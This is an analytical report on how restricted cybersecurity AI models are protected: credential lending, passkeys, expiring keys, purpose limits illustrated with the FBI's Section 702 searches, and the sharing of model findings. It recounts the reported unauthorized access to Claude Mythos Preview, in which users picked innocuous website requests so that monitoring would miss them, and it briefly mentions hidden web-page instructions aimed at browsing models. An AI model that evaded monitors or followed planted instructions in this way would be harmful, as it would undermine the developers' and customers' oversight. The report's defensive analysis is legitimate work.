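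Everything else comes from an April 21 Bloomberg story based on documents and a person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model that day, but weaker evidence of when the group gained access or what it had done since. Other outlets mostly retold Bloomberg's story, so their agreement adds little evidence.

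According to Bloomberg, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model, and had used it regularly for two weeks when the story appeared. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* on April 23 that the group reportedly still had access. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined this person's valid access with information about where Anthropic kept its models, some of which came from a data breach at another company.

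The accounts differ on what the contractor did. SiliconANGLE reports that the group entered with the contractor's credentials. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the contractor got into the model first and then opened it to others. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says only that the contractor appears to have helped "at least in part". The difference matters because a contractor who lent a login knowingly broke a rule, while one whose login someone else took may not have broken any.

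The group, which described itself as curious, reportedly ran no cybersecurity prompts and gave the model simple tasks such as creating websites. SiliconANGLE and Tom's Hardware both report that it chose such tasks to avoid detection. A filter that looks for attacks would not flag a request for a website. If Bloomberg's account is right, outsiders used one of the most closely guarded models in the world this way for two weeks. Anthropic's mention of "a report" suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of it from journalists.

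As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, and nobody has established the contractor's motive. The contractor may have wanted to help or impress friends, or may not have agreed to the group's use. The group hid from Anthropic, which suggests that some members knew they were breaking the rules but doesn't show that they wanted to do damage. Whatever the motive, one contractor's access apparently gave a whole group regular use of a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After that, only the group's own restraint and whatever safeguards the model had limited that use to websites.

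### Passwords in hospitals

Hospitals are a better place to look for the causes of password sharing. They have strict rules requiring individual logins, to keep medical records private and to show who ordered each drug, but staff share passwords anyway.

Ayal Hassidim and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, asked medical staff four questions in an online form. Of 299 respondents, 220 (73.6%) had at some time obtained a colleague's password. All 45 residents, who are doctors in specialist training, had done so, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses. Only 171 people estimated how often it had happened, averaging 4.75 times. Respondents' reasons included having no account yet and having one without the permissions their work required. Employees at the energy company gave Kirlappos and colleagues similar reasons.

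The question covered respondents' whole careers, so 73.6% is not a monthly or yearly rate. It is the share of respondents who had obtained a password, not the share who had given one out, and one senior doctor could supply a dozen residents. The respondents were volunteers who answered an online form, so they may not represent hospital staff in general.

The difference between residents and nurses is more useful than the overall rate. It suggests that borrowing depends more on whether people's permissions match their duties than on carelessness, which is unlikely to explain why every resident reported borrowing. The sample is too small to prove this, and residents may have been more willing to admit it.

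*Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), by Ross Koppel, Sean Smith and colleagues, uses interviews and observation to describe such sharing on wards. Some clinicians left a computer logged in for the next person as a professional courtesy. Staff also put foam cups over sensors that logged people out when they walked away. A survey about passwords would miss both habits because neither requires anyone to reveal one.

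Sharing should be less common with restricted models than in hospitals. Hospital staff share computers, rotate between departments and may have a patient deteriorating in front of them, while a penetration tester usually has her own laptop and faces fewer emergencies. But some new colleagues, or colleagues from neighboring teams, will probably still be given tasks before they have the permissions to do them. A security team that takes on contractors for a two-week test will have people in that position quite often.

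### One lender is enough

The developer may care less about how common lending is than about whether it happens at all. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each of *n* users has a probability *p* of lending access in a given month, and each decides independently, the chance of at least one loan is

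1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The term in brackets is the chance that one person lends nothing, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that nobody does. Suppose *p* is 1%, a figure invented for the example:

| Users | Chance of at least one loan in a month | Average number of loans in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 75 | 53% | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 20 |

The first two sizes are Anthropic's caps, and 2,000 could be a large organization with Defense Access. Small teams are much less likely to have a loan in any one month, but over a year the chance for the team of 25 rises to about 95%. A cap on users delays the first loan and reduces the number of loans, but it can't be relied on to prevent them.

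The weakest assumption is that people lend independently of one another. People who work together face the same deadlines, outages and managers, so they tend to lend at the same time. Suppose a team of 75 lends nothing in four months out of five, but an urgent project in the fifth raises each person's chance of lending to 5%. The average monthly chance is still 1% per person, but the chance of at least one loan in a randomly chosen month falls from 53% to about 20%. In the busy month, a loan is almost certain and the team should expect about four. The simple formula therefore overstates the risk in quiet months and understates it in busy ones, when an administrator could usefully be on call.

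Lending may also spread, because a programmer who has borrowed a login knows that the team does this and would find it awkward to refuse when someone asks for his. An average lending rate of 1% may come from one person who lends his login most months, perhaps because he sits next to the contractors, and 74 who never do. A company could deal with that by talking to one person, whereas a rate of 1% across the whole team would call for a change in the system.

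The formula also ignores how long each loan lasts. The number of loans open at once is roughly the number that begin each month times the average number of months they last. The team of 75 starts 0.75 loans a month. If borrowed access works for six months, about 4.5 loans are open on an average day. If it stops after a week, the figure is below 0.2, and on most days nobody outside the team has working access. Much of the benefit of expiring keys comes from shortening loans, even if they don't deter anyone from lending.

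### Logins that nobody can read out

Developers have concentrated on making credentials harder to steal. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced on April 30 that individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber who use its most permissive models would need a stronger account protection setting from June 1. The setting turns off passwords, requires passkeys or physical security keys, shortens sessions, and alerts the owner to each login.

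A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, while the private key stays with the user and signs a new challenge at every login, so the analyst has nothing to read out to the programmer over the phone. The signature also covers the site's address, so a signature obtained by a fake site does not work on the real one.

OpenAI's June rule still accepted passkeys that software stores and copies between a person's devices. Some password managers let people share these passkeys, so members could still share their logins. In July the company tightened the rule. Individual members had until September 1 to adopt a passkey held on a physical key, or their accounts would return to ordinary model access (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*). Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, announced that the requirement took effect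 that day.

Physical security keys have a strong record against phishing. Google gave them to all 85,000 of its employees in 2017 and later reported no successful phishing attack on an employee's account, according to The Next Web. But the keys don't prevent voluntary sharing. If a programmer asks a friend for her key, the friend can hand it over, along with its PIN if it has one.

Still, lending a security key differs from telling someone a password. If the analyst has only one key, she can't log in again until she gets it back, which reminds her to end the loan and gives her a reason to. A spare key weakens this effect. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* requires at least two secure sign-in methods, and Yubico sells OpenAI users a bundle of two keys, one of which can stay plugged into a laptop. The backup is sensible because people lose keys, but it also lets her lend one key and keep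 logging in with the other, so she may forget to ask for it back.

People will share physical credentials when logging in is slow enough. In 2007 Computer Weekly reported that a hospital trust in South Warwickshire, England, had let emergency staff share the smartcards that opened patient records, because each login took 60 to 90 seconds. National rules forbade this sharing. Logging in with a modern security key takes a tap and perhaps a PIN, so the pressure to share should be much weaker. In Mitchell's article, Yubico's chief executive, Jerrod Chong, reasonably describes it as a low-friction experience.

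A user who loses her sign-in methods must enter a recovery key and then wait 48 hours to get back in. OpenAI warns that someone who also loses the recovery keys may lose the account for good, and support staff can't reset it. These rules stop a thief from talking his way into an account, but they also give honest users a new reason to borrow logins. A researcher who leaves her security keys on a train on Thursday night can't get in before Saturday night, and if she has a vulnerability to confirm on Friday, the obvious solution is to borrow a colleague's login.

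Shorter sessions involve a similar trade-off. They limit how long someone can keep using a borrowed login after its owner has gone home, but everyone has to log in more often. If the extra logins become irritating, some people will look for a way to avoid them, such as a program that keeps the session active.

OpenAI's Advanced Account Security is unavailable for enterprise-managed accounts, but organizations can instead attest that their own single sign-on system uses phishing-resistant authentication. Anthropic also asks organizations to attest to their security controls. The developer then depends on the customer to set up and maintain those controls properly.

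### Keys that expire

API keys need separate treatment because a program running unattended can't tap a physical security key. A traditional API key works until somebody cancels it. It is easier to lend than a password because it usually needs no second factor, and easier to forget.

For Defense Access, Anthropic has limited the damage from shared keys by allowing only keys that expire within seven days. An engineer can still lend a colleague a key for an evening's repair, but it won't keep working for months if he forgets about it. If the colleague still needs access the next week, the engineer has to decide again and send another key. Some people will do so without thinking, but the renewal at least gives them an occasion to ask whether the colleague has her own access yet.

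Replacing keys every week also makes work for people who have never shared one. The analyst in the worked example spent part of her afternoon replacing a key in several scripts, and a team with dozens of scripts will need longer. Some teams will put the current key in a shared document so that everyone can find it, which gives each week's new key to anyone who can open the document.

From December 15, 2026, Defense Access no longer allows API keys, and Anthropic recommends that customers move to Workload Identity Federation. Enterprise DNA, a data and AI training company, explains that a program running on a company's servers already has an identity, which the cloud provider can certify with a signed token. The program sends this token to Anthropic, which checks it against rules set by an administrator. If the token matches, Anthropic returns an access token that expires in minutes, so nobody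 handles a lasting secret that they could paste into a chat.

This removes a chore as well as a risk, because engineers don't have to replace keys every week once an administrator has configured the trust rules. A large company with a cloud team will find the setup easier than an independent researcher with a few scripts on a laptop. Someone who can't get the new method working by the deadline may well ask to borrow access from a friend who has.

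Federation also authenticates a program, not the person who wants the result. If an engineer adds a colleague's job to an approved server, Anthropic will see the server it expects. The engineer's company could trace the job to the colleague if it keeps records, but Anthropic can't do so from the token alone. An administrator who writes a broad rule, such as one covering every program in a department, gives the whole department access without any individual sharing anything.

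### Seats, screens and favors

Named seats address account sharing by making legitimate access easier to see and count. Claude Console shows how many seats an organization is using in the two higher tiers. Anthropic advises customers to keep each level of access in its own workspace or role, and to give none of these levels to people outside security work. If a red team has spare seats, a new member can probably get one as easily as borrow a login, at least when the administrator is available.

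Named seats don't help the programmer from another department, because the red team's application does not cover him. They also don't help a full team, since adding a 76th seat suspends everyone's access, while sharing an account has no immediate effect. An administrator could free a seat by removing somebody who no longer needs one, but this requires checking who still uses the model, which is worth doing anyway but takes more work than ignoring a shared account.

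Even perfect authentication wouldn't stop the analyst from sharing her access. She can log in with her own hardware key, then turn the screen toward the programmer or let him sit down and type. The system could require another tap of the key before risky actions, but she is sitting beside him and can provide it. Continuously checking the user's face would stop some of this, but most security teams would surely resent the irritation and loss of privacy.

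Alternatively, she can run his prompt for him. She shares no credentials, and the number of users stays the same. The log correctly names her as the person at the keyboard, but it doesn't record who came up with the request. Anthropic's rules for managed services permit a supervised version of this. An approved firm's employees can use the model on a customer's behalf if they review the finished work and the customer neither prompts the model nor sees its raw output. In an informal favor, usually nobody reviews the work and the friend sees the raw output.

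Running the programmer's prompts for him is probably the least harmful way for the analyst to help him without permission. She reads each request before she sends it, she can refuse the next one, and he has no access once she goes home. Her judgment still replaces the administrator's, and she may not understand a request well enough to notice that it is dangerous. But if hardware keys and expiring tokens lead people to run prompts for one another instead of lending passwords, the developer is still better off.

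## Using approved access for other purposes

Even if the analyst at the water utility never lends her login, she can use it for work that nobody approved. Software can easily verify her identity by comparing her security key with a record, but it can't observe her purpose. A request to find weaknesses in a billing system is approved if the utility owns the system but not if her brother's employer does, and she might word it the same way in both cases. She also logs in only once a day, and her purpose can change several times after that.

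Someone who has a restricted model open all day may ask it to plan a holiday or check their home router's settings. Curiosity must be a strong motive too, since most people can't use these models. An engineer who tries one on an old exam question is probably not thinking about the contract. Requests from other people are harder to refuse. If the legal department asks the analyst whether a supplier's app is safe, the question may well fall within the approved purpose, because the app runs on the utility's computers. The same request from a neighboring utility would fall outside that purpose, even though she would be protecting a water supplier in both cases.

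Price discourages some use of approved access for other purposes. On Anthropic's Pro plan, individuals can use Mythos models only by paying for usage credits, so they have a reason to save the credits for serious work. An employee whose company pays the bill doesn't have that reason.

The developers' own employees could also use their approved access for other purposes, including access to models that nobody outside has. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules on approved purposes are mainly for customers, so outsiders can't tell whether an employee who tries an unreleased model on a crossword is breaking a rule or doing informal testing. It could easily be informal testing, because a developer needs to know how a new model handles ordinary requests.

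### What a harmless task costs

The Cyber Verification Program loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so planning a holiday with a restricted model is hardly more dangerous than with a public one. But unrelated tasks carry indirect risks. Each extra task keeps a privileged session open for longer. If the model can browse, it may also read a web page where a stranger has hidden instructions for it, and tricking a model with looser safeguards is more dangerous. The user's private questions also end up in Anthropic's logs.

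Personal tasks also make intruders harder to spot in usage records. The group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April reportedly asked it for simple websites to avoid notice. Suppose a red team makes 10,000 requests a week and an intruder adds 50 requests for websites. If the team uses the model only for security work, all 50 look unusual. If 5% of the team's requests are personal, the intruder's 50 are among 550 requests unrelated to security, and a reviewer who checks one of these at random will usually find a team member's personal request.

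Finally, using approved access for other purposes makes it harder to keep the group of users small. A few personal questions a week make an otherwise unused account look active, so an administrator is less likely to reclaim it. A team that uses a restricted model to write its slides also has a weak argument for denying other teams access to it.

Using approved access once to plan a holiday is still a minor violation, and an employer who punished it as severely as leaking an exploit would lose credibility it needs to enforce other rules. The simplest remedy is probably to give approved users an ordinary model that is just as easy to open.

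### Internal and external use

Anthropic's program distinguishes internal from external use, a purpose limit that is easier to check than most. Internal use means security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers looking for flaws in other companies' products under their bug bounty programs, as long as the researcher works independently and not for a client. External use means security work for customers or on a product that customers use. Once Anthropic has approved an organization for internal use, the organization must apply separately for each service or product that involves external use.

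This distinction depends on who owns a system and who is paying, which can often be confirmed from invoices and contracts, rather than on the user's intentions. It also reflects the limits of vetting, because Anthropic has checked the security firm but not its clients. In an earlier version of the program's rules, Anthropic warned that capabilities are more likely to be "passed on or repurposed" when an organization mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

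Suppose a twelve-person consultancy has Defense Access to protect its own systems, and on Friday evening a client, a dental practice, sends it a suspicious file. Defense Access supports malware analysis, the consultant is trained in it, and the dentist is a victim, but analyzing the file for a client is still external use. Doing so without approval is grounds for removal from the program. An application for a managed service takes about a week, and the firm must name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. The consultant could try a public model, which can sort security alerts but may refuse to take the malware apart. She has a strong reason to break the rule, and the dentist is obviously not the kind of client it is meant to guard against.

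The neighboring utility is a less clear case, but working on its systems is still external use, because internal use covers only the systems of the analyst's own organization. She might tell herself that the neighbor isn't a customer, since it pays nothing, and that the rules on external use therefore don't apply.

In Claude Console, administrators attach the program to particular workspaces, which can't include the default one, so a firm can do its internal security work in one workspace and serve customers from another with the ordinary safeguards. The software still can't detect whose file the consultant uploads. But she has to choose the internal workspace before she uploads the dentist's file there, which makes an accident less likely, and the dentist's name will look out of place to anyone who reviews the records.

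Team plans have no such separation. After approval, access turns on automatically for every user, and Anthropic tells these organizations not to serve customers from the account until it has approved the service. This is awkward for a consultancy, whose business is serving customers. It could open a second organization for client work, since approval doesn't carry over between organizations, but its staff would then have to remember to switch. An employee who forgets has made an honest mistake, and she may not know that her usual account has looser safeguards. Until 2021, the FBI had a similar default in a far more sensitive system.

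### The FBI's searches of Section 702 data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. This includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. The FBI receives the communications collected from a small share of targets, under 4% in 2024, and its staff can search them by name, telephone number or email address. The fullest public account of these searches is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered.

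To search lawfully, the searcher must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and choose terms that don't bring up other material unnecessarily. Until April 2024 the FBI could also search for evidence of a crime, with some restrictions. Its searchers had valid accounts, so whether a search was lawful depended on what they were looking for and what they already knew.

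From about 2016, the Justice Department lawyers who audit the searches found more and more violations, many of which they attributed to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rule. Staff would, for example, check a whole group of people for anything suspicious, with no particular reason to expect foreign intelligence about each one. Because a tool called a batch job ran many searches at once, one bad decision could lead to thousands of violations. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the program, found that the FBI's practice was inconsistent with both the statute and the Constitution. *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022), from the privacy group EPIC, recounts an earlier finding that FBI and Justice Department lawyers disagreed about what the search rule required.

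In 2019 the FBI began requiring a written reason for searches about Americans, but users could pick one from a menu. The violations continued. Staff ran batch searches on people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also ran searches on members of Congress.

Many other users did not know that they were searching Section 702 data. FBI systems searched several databases at once and included this data unless the user opted out. The FBI had chosen this default so that nobody would miss a threat.

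Some violations were honest mistakes caused by the default, and others came from people who misunderstood the standard. Published figures don't show how many people knew they were breaking the rule. The motives may not all have been good, either. CDT's *FISA Section 702 Issue Brief* (2023), by a civil liberties group, treats the searches for protesters, donors and journalists as abuse. The case is better evidence of how software affects compliance with a purpose rule than of why people knowingly break one.

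The FBI case is fairly comparable in its number of users and their training. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people at the FBI searched the data in the year from April 2024, about as many as might use a restricted model at a large company, and they had to pass yearly training to keep their access. However, the FBI had a court and a team of outside lawyers checking its work, and a typical customer of an AI developer has neither.

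### What changed from 2021

In June and August 2021 the FBI changed the default in its two main systems, so that users had to choose to include Section 702 data. From June, users also needed a lawyer's approval before running a batch of 100 or more searches. That autumn the FBI replaced the menu of reasons with an empty box where users had to write the facts behind each search about an American. More controls followed, and the official counts of such searches fell steeply. The latest counts are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

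| December to November | Search terms about Americans | Main changes during the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 852,894 | None; the menu of reasons dates from 2019 |
| 2020–21 | 2,964,643 | Data excluded by default; approval for large batches; reasons in the user's own words |
| 2021–22 | 119,383 | High-level approval for searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2022–23 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated negligence; reasons before the search; approval for every batch |
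| 2023–24 | 5,518 | A lawyer's approval for nearly every search about an American |
| 2024–25 | 7,413 | The FBI switches off an unrecorded filter, then restores it with recording |

The number fell by 96% from 2020–21 to 2021–22, but a single investigation into foreign hackers who were trying to break into US infrastructure accounted for most of the increase in 2020–21. From 2019–20 to 2021–22, the number fell by 86%.

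The counting method also changed, but this did not create the decline, which appears under the old method too. The old method included repeated searches for the same term, which the table leaves out. The government's first figure for 2020–21, which used the old method, was just under 3,394,053, as Nextgov's *FBI Ran Over 3 Million Searches on Americans' Electronic Data* (2022) reported. The count for 2021–22 under the same method was about 204,000, a fall of 94%, according to Daily Express' *FBI FISA queries into US citizens plummet by 95%, new data shows*.

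One American may account for ten of the search terms the FBI counts, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. If a single term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50, so a drop in batch jobs lowers the total by more than the number of Americans involved. The count also depends on users labeling their searches correctly. In 2021 auditors found more than 60,000 labeling errors, over 90% of which were searches about Americans that users had not marked as such.

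The error rate fell too. About 9.4% of the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed failed the legal standard in 2021, and 3.1% failed in 2022. In the year from April 2024, the lawyers reviewed all of the roughly 9,089 searches that users had labeled as being about Americans, and 68 (0.7%) failed. Typing errors caused 37 of these failures, because nobody has a factual basis for searching for a misspelled name. In another 13, the user left out a limit on the search or ran one that was too broad. The other 18 searches lacked sufficient facts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, found 98.5% compliance with the latest rules in its 2026 report, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

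Among searches that users had not labeled as being about Americans, one person ran 43 that broke the purpose rule. The person was looking for spam to mark as reviewed and of no interest, which was useful but did not count as searching for foreign intelligence. In September 2024 the court approved an exception for this work. When a harmless breach keeps recurring, the rule's writers may have overlooked a legitimate task.

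### Why the searches fell

In April 2022, the surveillance court called the new default "the only apparent explanation" for a steep fall in FBI searches over three months. If the court was right, much of the earlier searching served no purpose, so the FBI lost little when it stopped.

But the approval rule for large batches began in the same summer, so the two can't be fully separated in the data. Auditors had traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. After September 2023, when every batch needed a lawyer's approval, they found only two searches within batches that failed the legal standard. The number of batches also fell, from 51 in spring 2022 to none in winter 2023–24.

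A less welcome explanation for the decline is that staff stopped running searches they should have run. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General about long approval forms, tiredness with audits and fear of "FISA jail", the staff's name for penalties under which an employee could lose access to the data after a third negligent violation within two years. Many searches also return nothing, so staff may not think they are worth the effort. But no witness who ran searches admitted to being reluctant themselves; they had heard about the reluctance from colleagues. The oversight board took the decline as a sign that the reforms deter unnecessary searches, but shared the worry that they also discourage proper ones.

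Nobody has formally analyzed the causes of the decline, but the timing suggests that they differed from year to year. The new default fits the collapse in late 2021 but can't easily explain the further 90% fall in 2023–24, more than two years after it took effect. The obvious new obstacle was a requirement Congress imposed in April 2024 that a supervisor or a lawyer approve nearly every search about an American. The FBI chose to let only lawyers give that approval. An AI developer that required a reason for every prompt would also struggle to interpret a fall in use, because its logs wouldn't show the work people decided not to do.

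### Searches that nobody counted

In August 2024 the Justice Department's lawyers learned about a filter in the FBI's main search system. A user reading a foreign target's communications could pick one of the target's contacts and see only that person's messages. The lawyers concluded that each choice was a new search and had to meet the same rule as any other search. The software had never recorded these choices or required users to give a reason, and staff had apparently treated them as a way of sorting results.

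The lawyers thought that most of the filtered searches would have met the legal standard, because each one narrowed a search that had already been run. Goitein (2026), in testimony to Congress that called for sweeping reform, replied in effect that nobody can know, since the FBI neither tracked nor audited them. Both points are reasonable, but the second means that the 5,518 searches in 2023–24 and the high compliance rate cover only the searches that the FBI recorded. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with recording and the usual prompts. These changes may account for some of the rise to 7,413, although ODNI doesn't give them as a reason.

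The problem persists. On March 17, 2026, the court renewed the Section 702 program for a year but raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the National Security Agency and other agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, cites press reports that the FBI had been using a second, similar tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. In a letter to his colleagues, Senator Ron Wyden (2026) mentions "serious abuses". The court's opinion is secret, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the violations were. EPIC sued to obtain it on November 24. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues under the certification the court approved in March.

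The same gap could easily occur in an AI access program. Suppose the analyst states her purpose when she opens a project, and an AI agent then works on it for six hours. If the agent follows a connection from the utility's billing system to the supplier's server, its work is outside the approved purpose, but the software doesn't prompt her to state a new one because nobody has opened a new project.

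### Asking for a reason

Computer scientists have tried to build purpose into the permission system itself. In purpose-based access control, which Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li set out for databases in 2005, each piece of data carries a set of allowed purposes *A* and a set of prohibited purposes *F*. Each request carries a purpose *p*. The system grants the request if

*p* ∈ *A* and *p* ∉ *F*

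that is, if the purpose is on the allowed list and not on the prohibited one. Purposes can form a tree, so that permission for "security work on our own systems" also covers "malware analysis" beneath it. For the consultancy, *F* would contain client work until Anthropic approved it.

A computer can easily make the comparison, but finding out *p*, the user's purpose, is hard. The system can ask the user, but she may give the wrong answer. It can also infer her purpose from her job, the program she is using or the workspace she is in, but this fails when she does several kinds of work in the same place.

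The FBI's current software prompts users to state the purpose of a search of Section 702 data. If a user says that the search is only for evidence of a crime, the software blocks it and directs the user to a lawyer. If the user says that it is for foreign intelligence, the search can go ahead once the other requirements are met. Users who want the result will quickly learn which answer allows the search. The court had noticed something similar in 2021, when certain searches for evidence of a crime required its permission. The FBI reported that in three months it had run no searches about Americans solely for such evidence, which the court said "strains credulity". Staff may not have lied, because an agent investigating a crime with a foreign connection can sincerely describe the purpose as foreign intelligence, especially when the other label means extra work.

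The timing of the question matters too. Until September 2023, the FBI's software had users enter a reason after running a search but before seeing the contents. Some users found workarounds that let them read the contents without entering anything. The FBI closed these by moving the question to before the search.

Written reasons still have advantages over a menu. They make the user stop and think, and they give an auditor something to compare with the facts. The Justice Department's lawyers and the inspector general both believe written reasons helped reduce violations, though so many controls changed at once that nobody can measure the effect. Reasons also protect honest users, who may not remember months later why they ran a search. Since June 2023, one FBI field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all Section 702 searches, including those about foreigners.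 Its staff told the inspector general that they appreciated the "top cover" and that the lawyers could handle the work.

But people can learn what to write in a free-text field just as they can learn which menu option to pick. "Authorized testing of company systems" would fit almost everything a penetration tester does, and once a reviewer has accepted it, colleagues will copy it. Users of a restricted AI model can also have the model write a convincing justification in seconds.

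A better question has an answer that somebody else can check, such as a ticket number, a server name or the name of the person who authorized the test. Anthropic already requires in-house red teams to confirm, when they apply, that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An employer could ask for that person's name at the start of each project. The analyst who wants to help the neighboring utility would have no name from her own company to enter. She could invent one, but most well-meaning people would probably ask for permission before they would lie in writing to do a favor.

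## Passing on what the model produced

The analyst at the water utility can keep her login to herself, stay within her approved purpose and still break an access rule by passing on what the model produced. Suppose she asks the model about the utility's billing software and it finds a serious flaw. The software's supplier and every other utility that bought it would want to know, and she can send them the answer with one click.

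An access program controls who may query the model. The model's answers are ordinary text that anyone with a copy can use without an account. If the developer revokes the analyst's login, she can't ask anything new, but the answer she sent the supplier stays in its inbox, ticket system and backups.

A copied answer is still worth less than a login, because its holder can't ask follow-up questions or have the model adapt an exploit when the software changes. It also loses most of its value to an attacker once everyone has repaired the flaw, so a repair is the closest substitute for taking the answer back. Repairs are slow, though. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 vulnerabilities that it had reported to open-source projects by November 2, and only 629 that, to its knowledge, the projects had patched. Some of the reports were only days old, but even a released patch protects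 only the users who install it.

### What different outputs give away

Outputs differ in how much of the model's ability they transfer:

| Output | Example | What the recipient gains |
|---|---|---|
| General summary | "We reported eleven serious flaws this quarter" | Almost nothing to act on |
| Finding that a flaw exists | "The billing software has a serious flaw" | A reason to look, and a place to start |
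| Full technical report | The flaw's location, its cause and how to confirm it | Enough for a specialist to repair or exploit it |
| Ready-to-use result | A working exploit or a finished patch | The result, without the specialist's skill |

The ranking is by what the output transfers, which is not always the same as the danger. A patch and an exploit are both ready to use, but most people can only do good with the patch. (An attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what changed, so even a patch gives something away.)

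The recipient also matters, because knowing only that a program has a flaw is much more useful to someone with a capable model that can search the program overnight than to someone who would need months to find the flaw. As public models improve, telling people that a flaw exists therefore becomes closer to telling them what it is. In its rules for researchers who test its products, Anthropic already asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company has confirmed in writing that they may.

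A large collection of answers can also transfer more than any single answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. One team's shared folder of transcripts would probably be too small for that, but the risk is another reason not to leave the folder open to the whole company.

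### Glasswing's confidentiality terms

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access program for Claude Mythos Preview, began in April 2026 with terms that kept findings inside the program. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* says partners passed findings to Anthropic but not to other defenders. Anthropic reported in June that partners did exchange information with one another and worked with third parties to check the model's findings, so the terms presumably allowed them to hire outside help. The terms gave partners much less freedom to warn outsiders who ran the same software.

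The partners themselves had wanted confidentiality. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that they sought assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. Their worry was reasonable, since a list of unrepaired flaws in a bank's systems would be very useful to a thief.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, made the main public objection in a letter to Anthropic, which appears in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He argued that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent risks. A large hospital or utility with access to Mythos, for instance, should be able to tell smaller ones with similar software what the model had found. He accepted that recipients would need vetting, and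 he urged OpenAI to allow the same sharing in Trusted Access for Cyber.

Gottheimer called the terms a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic replied that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA", only confidentiality protections in the agreements partners had signed. The distinction would have made little difference to an employee who wanted to warn another hospital.

On May 18 Anthropic announced that partners could generally say they were taking part. They could also share findings, best practices, tools and code, at their own discretion, with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Gottheimer's letter probably did not prompt the decision, though his office presented the decision as a response to it. Quartz (2026) dates the letter to the day of the announcement, and Anthropic had begun telling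 partners about the new terms the week before. Earlier criticism may have prompted the change.

Sharing remained subject to responsible-disclosure norms, under which the people who can fix a flaw are told about it before everyone else. Anthropic described the usual convention that month as publication 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The company has since shortened its own schedule. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets targets for sharing details publicly of 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch appears, if that is earlier. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the target is seven days. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. The new schedule covers flaws that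 Anthropic itself reports from January 1, 2027.

There is no sign that any partner broke the original terms. But if the critics described those terms correctly, a security manager at a partner hospital who wanted to warn a rural clinic at the start of May would have had to breach her employer's contract or leave the clinic exposed. By the end of May, she could have given the warning without breaking any rule. Anthropic had removed a possible violation by changing the terms, without training or monitoring anyone.

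The new terms still let the partner decide whether and when to warn the clinic. The Next Web points out that Glasswing's members continued to learn about flaws before everyone else, which many critics had objected to. More people now also hear about some flaws before a patch exists. That drawback seems justified when the people who hear run the vulnerable software, and less so when they are merely curious.

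### Raw output and reviewed deliverables

When an approved firm provides a managed service, Anthropic requires the firm's staff to review deliverables, such as a findings report or patched code, before customers receive them. The firm may not give customers the model's raw output.

A related category, constrained products, covers software built on the model. Customers can use the software but can't direct the model, and they don't see its raw output either. In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for any products. By early December, it was accepting applications for constrained products at the Defense Access level, but not for products that let customers prompt the model.

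Most obviously, a reviewer can catch the model's mistakes. Of 1,752 suspected open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May, human reviewers found that 165 were not real and only 62.4% deserved the rating. By November, outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed, which covered all levels of severity. Results vary with the software. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, encountered many false alarms, especially in C and C++ code, although Anthropic says Cloudflare's team considered the model's overall false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

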